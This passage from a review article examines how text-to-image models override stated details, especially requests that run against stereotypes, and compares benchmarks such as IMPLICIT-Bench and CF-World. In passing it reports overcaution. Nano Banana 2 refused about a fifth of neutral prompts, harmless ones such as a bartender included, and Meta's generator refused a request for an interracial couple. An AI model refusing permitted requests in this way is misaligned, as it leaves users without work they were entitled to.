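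*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes a related problem with guidance, which concentrates the output on the most common ways of satisfying a prompt and suppresses rare ones. Even if the knight is reliably old, stronger guidance may make him the same white-bearded man every time. An old woman in armour would become even rarer unless the prompt asked for her.

### Taking an association out of the words

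Another approach is to change the embeddings so that the other words pull less strongly toward a default. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, studied how details such as clothing affect a character's gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving an assistant a scarf raised the measured gender imbalance from below 0.6 to over 0.9, where 0 is an even split. Giving secretaries a briefcase made their gender split more even. Changing only the colour of a hat could also change the split.

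Their *bias adherence score* estimates how much of the association with a gender comes from the surrounding words and how much from the main noun. Let $c_m$ be the embedding of the main noun, such as "assistant", and $c_i$ the embedding of each selected word, including the noun. Let $p_k$ be the average embedding of 1,000 generated pictures of gender $k$. The share from the surrounding words is

$$B_{m,k}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne m}\exp\big[(\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i))/\tau\big]}{\sum_i\exp\big[(\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i))/\tau\big]}.$$

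The cosines measure similarity, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar words dominate. The final score is the largest distance from an even split between the noun and its surroundings, $B_m=\max_k|0.5-B_{m,k}|$.

A high score suggests that one part of the prompt dominates, which Li and colleagues take as a warning of a strong association. The measure is indirect because it compares the noun with the words around it instead of comparing men with women. Every extra word also adds a positive amount to the numerator, so a longer description increases the surrounding words' share even if the added words have little to do with gender.

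To weaken an association, the method removes the part of a word's embedding $c$ that points in the direction of a gender word's embedding $s$:

$$c^*=c-\frac{c\cdot s}{s\cdot s}\,s.$$

If $c$ were (3, 4) and $s$ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). During denoising, the system keeps checking whether the picture leans toward one gender. If it does, the system adds back some of what it removed for the other gender.

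Li and colleagues tested this on 36 occupations with added objects and colours, making 200 pictures for each occupation. The average gender imbalance fell from 0.69 to 0.04, while the score for matching the prompt fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. An earlier method, FairQueue, achieved the same balance but lowered the matching score to 0.45, often because it left out signs of the person's profession.

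For "an assistant wearing a pink hat", removing the "woman" direction from either "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a man, but removing it from both produced a hat with nobody wearing it. Li and colleagues explain that the "woman" direction also contains much of what makes the subject human. Removing youth from "knight" might similarly remove some of the strength or armour that makes the figure a knight.

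The prompts didn't state a gender, so the study shows how one detail changes the default for another. It doesn't measure how often a model overrides a request. Its goal of an even split also wouldn't satisfy the user who wrote the fairy-tale prompt, who wants an old knight every time.

### Images from multimodal language models

Some newer systems generate pictures inside, or directly from, a language model that also handles conversation. The language model processes the prompt, so the picture can draw on that model's knowledge and on earlier messages. *BLIP3-o* (2025) describes an open design in which a language model produces a set of visual features and a diffusion model turns them into a picture. A detail could still be lost between the two models. If the features don't record which man is old, the diffusion model has to fill in the ages from its own defaults.

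Outsiders know less about the best-known systems, which OpenAI and Google run. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, researchers tried to infer the design from its output. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures from each of two kinds of generator, one that used diffusion and one that predicted tokens at finer and finer scales. The classifier labeled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion. *VTBench* (2025) instead concluded that GPT-4o probably generates text and picture tokens with one model. Neither result is conclusive, because the classifier could choose only between the two kinds of generator it had learned, and *VTBench* relied on the kinds of errors GPT-4o made.

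One of those errors closely resembles an override. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to copy unreadable text exactly, it tended to write readable words instead. A stronger language model may be better at identifying who should be old, but it also has strong defaults of its own.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, the company declined to say whether the model uses diffusion, token prediction or a combination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data and safeguards but not the architecture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts use of its image tools at 4 billion pictures a week. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) identifies Gemini 3 Flash as the model's basis and lists both text and pictures as output, but these details don't establish how the system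 makes the pixels.

OpenAI and Google both describe a planning stage for their image models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the prompt and can search the web before producing the final picture. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image also reasons before rendering and checks details such as lighting and camera angle.

For the fairy-tale prompt, a plan could put the old knight on the left and the young king on the right before any layout exists. That might keep each age with the right figure and give each figure a suitable build from the start. But a language model writes the plan, so the genre can influence the plan too. If it describes "a wise king and his brave knight" without their ages, those details are lost before the system starts to draw.

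## Tests that ask image models to go against a stereotype

A *counter-stereotypical request* names an attribute opposite to the one people commonly associate with a role or group, as in a request for a female furniture mover. It is the most direct test for overrides because researchers can count how often the picture shows what the prompt named. From 2022 to 2024, researchers and journalists tried this with small sets of prompts on models that are now old. A 2026 benchmark with more than 1,800 scenes compared the failures with each model's defaults. All of this work concerns social stereotypes rather than genre.

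### Early tests with poverty and wealth

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E. When they asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "a poor person", it produced faces with dark skin. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, along with some features people associate with whiteness, such as blue eyes. The model seems to have added part of the stated detail to its default instead of replacing it.

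They also asked for an African man with his "fancy house" and with his "mansion", and both times got a simple hut or a broken-down building. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. Showing a hut instead of a mansion clearly overrides the prompt. The last result is harder to classify because the prompt called the man wealthy but didn't describe the house. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion did find a suitable photograph, of a man in opulent African clothing in front of an ornate house.

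DALL·E failed differently with the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", showing a visibly disabled person who appeared to be listening while someone else led. Replacing "disabled" with "blonde" fixed the problem.

Bianchi and colleagues selected striking examples and didn't report how often these requests failed. A handful of pictures can't establish their conclusion that Stable Diffusion is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness. One of the weaker examples is the prompt "a white terrorist", which often produced men with long beards. The paper treats the beards as a Middle Eastern stereotype, but a white man can have a long beard.

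### Two people in one picture

In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and two colleagues tried to reverse the familiar image of a white doctor saving African children, using Midjourney 5.1, a commercial image generator. One of their prompts, quoted by Oxford's Ethox Centre, was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism".

According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, the children in the pictures were almost always Black. Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 pictures. Midjourney readily produced Black African doctors and suffering white children when the team asked for them separately.

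The doctors were white in only about 6% of the pictures, but the requested white children hardly ever appeared. Most of the pictures therefore didn't show a white saviour, because they kept the stated detail about the doctor, which goes against the stereotype, and lost only the one about the children.

The team asked for pictures of a traditional African healer helping white children, and the results sometimes put the traditional dress on the wrong person. Of 152 pictures, 25 showed white men wearing beads and bold prints. One picture did show a Black healer with a white child, but the child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces. The team also asked for pictures of HIV patients receiving care, and 148 of the 150 patients were Black. If these prompts didn't mention race, that figure reflects a default.

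Alenichev stressed that this was not a rigorous study. The team kept changing the prompts as they looked for one that worked, so the counts don't give a failure rate for any single prompt.

The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got people who looked ragged and poor. He got the pictures he wanted after supplying about 40 photographs as examples.

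AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a similar test of Midjourney, Kandinsky and Adobe Firefly. The prompt described a doctor from Ghana talking to a child in a hospital in Oslo. None of the three produced a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child in 16 pictures. But the prompt didn't mention anyone's skin colour, and as AlgorithmWatch acknowledges, not every child in an Oslo hospital is light-skinned, so the result is better evidence that the models have a default than that they override stated details.

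In April 2024 Mia Sato, a reporter at The Verge, asked Meta's image generator for pictures of an Asian man with a white wife, or an Asian man and a white woman on their wedding day. VentureBeat's *Meta’s image generator has a problem with some mixed-race couples and friends* reports that she tried dozens of times and got an accurate picture only once, for an Asian woman with a white husband. Thorbecke's *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* describes CNN's similar requests the next day.

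| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| An Asian man with a white wife | Two East Asian people |
| An Asian woman with a white husband | Two East Asian people |
| A Black woman with a white husband | Black couples |
| An Asian woman and her white friend | Two Asian women |
| A Black woman and her Asian friend | Two Black women |
| A Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | A Black man in a yarmulke and an Asian woman |

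In all five failures, both people had the race of the person CNN mentioned first. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion, where the second object in a prompt lost its attributes more often. But the CNN article doesn't report the same requests with the two people in reverse order, so word order may not be the reason.

After many attempts, CNN also got a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman. When CNN asked for "an interracial couple", the generator refused. Thorbecke cites census figures showing that about 19% of married opposite-sex couples in the United States were interracial in 2022. A week after the first report, NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* found that the generator could produce an Asian man with a white woman but still failed with some prompts.

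Adding a second person to the prompt can also change a default when the prompt doesn't state the attribute. Wan and Chang (2024) showed this in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* with their Paired Stereotype Test. They asked DALL·E 3 for a person in a job associated with men next to a person in a job associated with women, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. Pairing 20 jobs of each kind in both orders gave 800 prompts. Human annotators labelled each figure as masculine or feminine.

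Their *stereotype score* gives each figure +1 if its gender matches the stereotype for the job and −1 if it doesn't. They average these values and multiply by 100, so an even split scores 0 and a full match scores 100. For jobs associated with men, the score was −30 with one person in the picture and about 50 with two. Here are the scores converted into shares of figures:

| Figures that match the stereotype | One person | Two people |
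|---|---|---|
| Men in jobs associated with men | 35% | 75% |
| Women in jobs associated with women | 75% | 73% |

DALL·E 3 usually drew a CEO or a mechanic as a woman when the picture showed one person, but as a man when it also showed an assistant or a secretary. The one-person results come from only three pictures per job, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A test that used only one-person pictures would have missed this difference.

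Wan and Chang also count more than 74% of the paired pictures as biased. This number is less informative than the scores because it seems to include every picture in which at least one of the two figures matches the stereotype, which would happen 75% of the time if the genders were random. The prompts named jobs but not genders, so the test doesn't measure how often DALL·E 3 ignores a request for a female CEO with a male assistant.

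Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Midjourney or Meta tests on image products from 2025 or 2026, so those failures may no longer occur. Some newer work uses general instructions instead of stated details. For example, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tests prompts for a CEO or a nurse that include a request to avoid stereotypes and ensure diversity across a batch of pictures, an instruction that no single picture can contradict.

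### How IMPLICIT-Bench works

Older benchmarks usually measured either a model's defaults or its ability to draw a stated attribute. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both in the same scene, which makes it possible to compare a request that agrees with a model's default with one that contradicts it.

They started with 5,737 pairs of sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections that people wrote to test language models for bias. In one pair, for example, one sentence says that Jerome was fast and athletic and the other says the same of Tom, using the names to suggest a Black man and a white man. A language model extracted the contrast from each usable pair and wrote a *triplet* of prompts about one scene. For this pair, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field", the stereotype prompt asks for a Black person, and the anti-stereotype prompt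 asks for a white person.

| Scene | Stereotype prompt adds | Anti-stereotype prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| A mover helping with relocation | man | woman |
| A person playing a console game | teenager | elderly person |
| A chess player looking at the board | smart | dumb |
| A person at a birthday party with balloons and toy cars | with autism | without autism |

This produced 4,705 candidate triplets. Dai and colleagues generated three pictures for each prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, using a different random starting point, or seed, for each picture. Two other models then rated how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. If $s_n$, $s_s$ and $s_a$ are the ratings for the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures from the same seed, the neutral picture's lean is

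$$\Delta x=|s_n-s_a|-|s_n-s_s|.$$

If the neutral mover scores 4, the man 5 and the woman 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. Dai and colleagues kept the 1,831 triplets (39% of the candidates) whose average lean was positive according to at least one rating model. Requiring both models to agree would have left 978.

Most of the selected scenes have a stereotyped default because the researchers looked for one. The lean was partly due to chance, since with three new seeds only 61.2% of a sample of selected triplets still leaned toward the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of a sample of rejected ones.

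The selection rule may also have excluded some of the worst failures from the benchmark, where the anti-stereotype prompt had no effect. If a request for a woman mover produces a picture with the same rating as the neutral one, the first term of the formula is zero and the lean can't be positive.

The neutral prompts don't state the attribute, but many of their scenes hint at it. In a sample of 300 candidates, another model found only 37% of the neutral prompts free of hints toward either side. The same subject could also lean differently in its scene than in a plain "photo of" prompt. A stated detail may therefore have to compete with the scene, as "unmarried" does with "fairy tale", and the ages in plain pictures of "a knight" may not predict the age of a knight who kneels before a queen.

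### The human check

Twelve student volunteers from the researchers' own group checked 100 of the triplets. They called the association a real stereotype in 75.9% of their judgements, rejected it as one in 7.3%, and were unsure in the rest. They also rated the pictures on the 0–5 scale without knowing which prompt had produced them. Their average ratings were 3.78 for the stereotype pictures, 3.17 for the neutral ones and 1.60 for the anti-stereotype ones.

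The volunteers' average ratings correlated well with those of the two rating models (0.76 and 0.78). Agreement was higher for race, gender, profession and age (0.84) than for the other categories (0.51 and 0.60). In one picture, a woman sat in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The volunteers gave it an average of 0.42, but both models gave it 4, apparently because the trophies led them to rate the room instead of the woman.

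For the main results, Dai and colleagues used a simpler question that avoids some of these problems. They showed a model each picture without its prompt and asked which of two descriptions, such as "man" or "woman", fitted the subject better, with "neither" also allowed. The volunteers didn't answer this question, so their ratings support the model's labels only indirectly.

Two models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, labelled all the pictures. They gave the same answer 77% of the time and chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of the pictures. Most of their disagreements were about whether a picture showed either attribute clearly enough, and GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often.

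### Requests that agree with the default and requests that contradict it

These are Qwen3-VL's labels for Qwen-Image's pictures.

| Prompt | Shows the stereotype | Shows the anti-stereotype | Shows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.5% | 5.4% | 42.0% |
| Stereotype | 72.0% | 2.7% | 25.3% |
| Anti-stereotype | 16.7% | 48.1% | 35.2% |

Stereotype prompts succeeded 72.0% of the time and anti-stereotype prompts 48.1%, a gap of 23.9 percentage points. With GPT-5.4's labels, the rates were 54.1% and 40.5%, a gap of 13.6 points, so the size of the gap depends partly on how often the labelling model answers "neither".

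Some "neither" answers were unavoidable. A picture of a man painting in a studio can't show whether he is gay or straight. In four categories (disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status), both requests succeeded for the same scene and seed at most 12% of the time. Dai and colleagues report the 151 triplets in these categories separately as diagnostic cases, but also include them in the overall rates. Both requests succeeded 57% of the time for age, 53% for gender, 35% for race and 20% for religion.

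The more revealing comparison groups the triplets by how strong the default was, measured by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. Dai and colleagues repeated this analysis with Stable Diffusion 3, an older open model that had not been used to select the scenes.

| Model and default | Stereotype prompts that succeed | Anti-stereotype prompts that succeed | Anti-stereotype prompts that produce the stereotype |
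|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, 0 of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image, 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image, 3 of 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 0 of 3 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 1 or 2 of 3 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 3 of 3 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

The last column shows overrides, where a model draws the stereotype despite an anti-stereotype prompt. Qwen-Image almost never does this in scenes where it has no default, but it does so 31.0% of the time where its default is strongest. For Stable Diffusion 3 the figure is 47.6%, which is higher than the share of its images that follow the prompt.

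The success rate for anti-stereotype prompts doesn't fall as the default gets stronger, and in Qwen-Image it rises from 38.9% to 53.5%. This is probably because the group without a default contains many attributes that are hard to draw or recognise, so most of its failures show neither attribute. Among pictures that show one attribute or the other, the success rate does fall, as expected. Qwen-Image drew the requested anti-stereotype in 93% of these pictures without a default, 81% with a weak one and 63% with the strongest. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 are 87%, 62% and 44%.

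The 97.3% success rate for stereotype prompts is also weak evidence that Qwen-Image follows the added word. Every neutral picture of those scenes already showed the stereotype, so a model that ignored the word would have scored just as well. The anti-stereotype prompts are a better test. When one added attribute asked for the opposite of the stereotype, just over half of the pictures showed it, compared with none of the neutral ones, so Qwen-Image clearly uses the stated detail even where its default is strongest.

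Even with a success rate of about one half, some scenes fail repeatedly, so trying again may not help. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled.

Overrides were still much more common with strong defaults in every version of the test that Dai and colleagues tried, but the exact rate is uncertain because it varied between versions. With new seeds, 32.3% of the anti-stereotype prompts in the strongest group produced the stereotype. The rate was 22.6% when GPT-5.4 both grouped the triplets and labelled the pictures, and 18.1% when Qwen3-VL grouped the triplets and GPT-5.4 labelled the pictures.

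These results show a correlation between strong defaults and overrides, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other. Scenes with strong defaults may differ in other ways, such as how easily the model can draw the two attributes. A causal test would have to change the default while keeping the request the same, for instance by training two copies of a model on different numbers of pictures of women working as movers. Even then, the model's failure to attach "woman" to the mover could contribute to the result.

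The rates also don't apply to counter-stereotypical requests in general. Dai and colleagues rejected most of the candidate scenes because they didn't lean toward the stereotype. In a sample of the rejected scenes, anti-stereotype prompts succeeded slightly more often than stereotype prompts (53.5% against 45.2%). The stereotypes come from English-language collections and mostly reflect attitudes in the United States. Each triplet also changes only one attribute, so the benchmark doesn't cover combinations such as a knight who is both old and a woman.

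### Newer commercial models

Dai and colleagues also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), but only on the neutral prompts. They used Qwen3-VL to rate how strongly each picture showed the stereotype and to check whether the picture matched the prompt.

| Model | Average stereotype rating (0–5) | Pictures that match the neutral prompt |
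|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% |

The commercial models were much better at drawing what the prompt described, but their defaults were about as stereotyped as the others'. For a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, all four models drew a white couple. Because they match ordinary prompts so well, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 may well follow "a woman mover" more reliably than Qwen-Image does, but the researchers didn't test them on any stereotype or anti-stereotype prompts.

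Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, and for 44.0% of those about race, so its average rating covers a different set of prompts from the other models'. Refusing a prompt is a different problem from overriding its details, but it also affected harmless requests, such as one for a bartender who has just taken a customer's order.

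## Whether strong expectations or weak composition explain the failures

When asked for "a woman mover", an image model might draw a man for either of two reasons. Its expectation that movers are men could be strong enough to override the word "woman". Or the model could be poor at composition, meaning it has trouble combining familiar parts in unusual ways, and it falls back on the expectation only after failing to combine "woman" with "mover". Weakening the link between movers and men would produce more women in the first case, but in the second it might only produce different wrong pictures.

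Let $q$ be the chance that the stated detail appears in the picture, and $d$ the chance that the default appears when the stated detail doesn't. The share of pictures with an override is $(1-q)d$. If weak composition alone explains the failures, a stronger default raises $d$ but doesn't change $q$. A stronger default lowers $q$ if it competes with the stated detail, as in the odds calculation for language models.

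| Situation | Strong prior predicts | Weak composition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The default gets stronger | Fewer requests succeed | As many succeed, but more failures show the default |
| An unusual request has no common rival | It usually succeeds | It fails about as often as other unusual requests |
| Something weakens the prior | More requests succeed | As many fail, with different results |

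Both explanations could be partly true, and for different models.

### Flat success and rising reversion

The IMPLICIT-Bench results seem at first to support weak composition. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image didn't succeed less often with anti-stereotype requests as its default strengthened (about 39% with no default and 53% with one), though it reverted to the stereotype more often. Between scenes with a weak default and those with the strongest, almost all the extra stereotyped pictures replaced ones that showed neither attribute, rather than successful ones. Stereotyped pictures made up about 5% of the failures with no default, 27% with a weak one and 67% with the strongest.

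Among pictures that show one attribute or the other, success falls as the default strengthens. Weak composition predicts much of this fall, so it is weaker evidence for a strong prior than it appears. If $q$ stays at 53% and $d$ rises from 27% to 67%, success among these pictures drops from 81% to 63%, as it did in the test, because more of the failures show the stereotype and are therefore counted.

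The flat success rate isn't good evidence for weak composition either. When GPT-5.4 both grouped the scenes and labelled the pictures, anti-stereotype success rose from 28.2% with no default to 59.4% with the strongest, which neither explanation predicts. The rise probably comes from how the scenes were grouped. A scene enters the strongest group only if the judge sees the stereotype in all three neutral pictures, so attributes that are hard to draw or recognise mostly end up in the group with no default. This raises success in the strong groups and could hide a fall caused by the prior.

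Without the four categories that are hardest to read, success in the strongest group is 54.2%. This is weak evidence because few scenes from those categories could have entered that group. The result also holds with new random seeds, where success was 40.0%, 48.8% and 51.9%.

IMPLICIT-Bench therefore supports the limited claim that a model's default largely determines what a failed picture shows. Whether the default also causes failures remains open. A better comparison would keep the attribute fixed, for instance by requesting a woman both in scenes where the model usually draws men and in equally simple scenes where it has no default. Dai and colleagues released their pictures and scores, so someone could try this with the existing data.

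### Rare scenes with and without a common rival

Another approach is to compare two rare scenes, only one of which becomes common when the roles are reversed. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that image models given "mouse chasing cat" tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse, but can draw "mouse chasing boy" correctly. Both scenes are rare, so a model that was merely bad at rare scenes should fail at both. This is the most direct support for the strong-prior explanation, but it rests on example pictures rather than a count of failures.

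Their measurements are harder to interpret. They tested five models on ten actions, such as chasing and riding, and scored the pictures with VQAScore, a model that rates how well a picture matches a sentence. When the prompt used the rare order, pictures from all five models matched the reversed sentence better than the prompt, by 10 to 23 points out of 100. SDXL, an open model from 2023, had the largest gap.

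| SDXL's pictures | Score for the common order | Score for the rare order |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the common order | 84.0 | 57.7 |
| Prompt names the rare order | 79.7 | 56.6 |

The two rows are almost the same. Either SDXL generates nearly the same scene for both prompts, or the scoring model gives the familiar sentence a higher score regardless of what the picture shows.

Malakouti and Kovashka then fine-tuned SDXL on intermediate scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. The reversed scene's lead over the requested one fell from 23.1 points to 7.9, mostly because the reversed scene's score dropped. The requested scene's score rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. By this measure, the default became less common, but the request did not succeed much more often, which is closer to what weak composition predicts. However, people preferred the new pictures to SDXL's in 69%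 of comparisons, so the score may understate the improvement.

Older work that counted scenes in the training data found little sign that familiarity with the reverse of a scene stops a model from drawing one absent from that data. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, searched the captions behind Stable Diffusion 2.1 for relations such as "dog chases ball". They generated one picture for each of 769 relations, and five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt. For relations that never appeared in the captions, the frequency of the reverse had no significant effect (−0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each tenfold increase, p = 0.38). The subject's usual role mattered more. The model had trouble drawing a ball that chases something because balls are normally chased.

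When a relation was more common than its reverse, each tenfold increase in the reverse's frequency did lower the rating, by 0.40. Lovering and Pavlick expected the opposite pattern, and concluded that they had no strong evidence that "horse riding astronaut" fails because "astronaut riding horse" is common. The unseen relations may have scored too low to drop much further, and the caption search was noisy. But expectations about a single object, such as the usual role of a ball, are also learned, so the result counts more against competition between two whole scenes than against learned expectations in general.

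In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), SDXL's failures on "a mouse chasing a cat" included 12 pictures with a missing animal and only 2 with the roles reversed. SDXL also left out an animal in 14 pictures of the more ordinary "a cat chasing a mouse", so it was struggling to draw two animals at all. After SDXL was fine-tuned on equal numbers of both scenes, its pictures of a mouse chasing a cat had fewer missing animals (4, down from 12) but more reversed roles (6, up from 2). Better composition seems to have made the default more visible. DALL-E 3 was better at drawing two animals and got "a dog chasing a cat" right in 21 of 30 pictures, but it did much worse on "a cat chasing a dog", even though that scene isn't especially strange.

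### CF-World

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested newer models on a much larger set of altered facts. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts. For an invented example, take a glass of iced water:

1. The factual prompt asks for the glass as it would normally look.
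2. The explicit prompt asks for a world where ice is heavier than water, with the ice lying at the bottom of the glass.
3. The implicit prompt describes the same world and the same glass but leaves out where the ice is.

The second prompt matters most here because it states the unusual detail outright. The third also requires the model to work out the consequence, so a failure there could come from faulty reasoning.

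Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios based on laws that middle schools commonly teach. Five of the researchers reviewed them and kept those that at least two reviewers approved. They rejected scenarios mostly for ambiguous pictures or faulty deductions. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, then scored every generated image by answering questions about the picture's quality, the consistency of the rest of the scene and the altered feature, which had the largest weight. If an image model scored below 0.5 on the factual version, Lei and colleagues set its scores for the other two versions to zero, so a small part of each drop reflects failures on the ordinary scene.

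They also calculated a *prior resistance rate*:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{mean explicit score}}{\sqrt{\text{mean factual score}}}.$$

For Nano Banana Pro (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image), this is 0.67 divided by the square root of 0.95, or 0.69. The metric's name overstates what it measures. It isn't a proportion, and a low value can come from either a strong prior or a weak ability to make unusual pictures. If the explicit score stays the same, the metric even rises when a model gets worse at ordinary scenes. Lei and colleagues treat it as a secondary summary.

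These are the results, with Qwen3-VL as the judge except where the heading names Gemini.

| Model | Factual | Explicit | Explicit, Gemini as judge | Implicit | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Nano Banana | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
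| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Z-image | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Show-o2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
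| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Every model does worse when the prompt states an altered outcome. Scores fall by about 0.27 for the four commercial models and by 0.39 to 0.51 for the ten open ones. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that writes out its reasoning before drawing, scores 0.44 on explicit prompts, compared with 0.29 for BAGEL.

Lei and colleagues suggest that models with better knowledge of the ordinary world can be less able to depart from it. Over five random seeds, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts (0.837 against 0.815) but lower on explicit ones (0.338 against 0.425). That result is reliable, but it covers only one pair of models. Across the whole table, the models that are best at ordinary scenes are also best at altered ones.

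The main scores can't separate the two explanations, because ice at the bottom of a glass is an unusual combination that also goes against a strong expectation.

### Rules, rare pairs and reworded prompts

Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the ten open models to find the cause. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary rule | Altered rule | Common pair | Rare pair | Gain from rewording |
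|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Show-o2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Z-image | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
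| FLUX.2-dev | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The rule test uses 198 prompts about abstract symbols, with 33 rules in ordinary and altered versions, such as gravity that pulls to the left. Most models did badly on both versions. Lei and colleagues conclude that following rules is the main bottleneck. This probably explains many failures on the implicit prompts, but it's less convincing for the explicit prompts, which already describe what the picture should show.

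Qwen-Image's score fell by 0.48 from factual to explicit prompts in the main benchmark, but did not fall when the altered rule applied to plain symbols. The strong-prior explanation predicts this, since symbols have few defaults that compete with the rule. However, the model scored only 0.40 on ordinary rules, so its score also had less room to fall.

To test rare pairs, the researchers took 113 pairs of concepts that seldom appear together from an existing collection and had Gemini write a common counterpart for each. A picture had to show both concepts in the right relationship. Models scored only 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs, and even the weakest model scored 0.80. This is evidence against the simplest version of weak composition, in which any unusual combination is likely to fail. Lei and colleagues warn against comparing scores across their tests because the items and criteria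 differ, but the drops of 0.39 to 0.51 on explicit prompts are much larger. One plausible reason is that a rare pair can leave each concept's own defaults intact. A model can still draw a knight beside a microwave as a tall young man, but it has to depart from that default to draw a sixty-year-old knight.

To try to weaken the prior directly, Lei and colleagues reworded the explicit prompts, replacing the names of key objects or attributes with descriptions and keeping the altered law the same. If a name triggers its usual picture, a description should do so less strongly. All ten models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. For SANA, Janus-Pro and BAGEL-CoT, the gain was no larger than the variation between random seeds. FLUX.2-dev gained the most but still reached only 0.51, far below its factual score of 0.81.

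Names probably trigger priors but aren't the main cause of the failures. Priors could still contribute without the name, because the default may be tied to the concept of a knight, which a good description also evokes. The test also didn't compare these results with reworded factual prompts, so some of the gain could come from more explicit wording.

The CF-World results fit a mix of strong expectations and weak composition better than either explanation alone. Unusual combinations lower performance somewhat by themselves, and the drop seems to be much larger when the request changes something the model already associates with the object. But none of these tests varies the strength of a default while keeping the difficulty of the drawing the same.

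### Whether the judges share the priors

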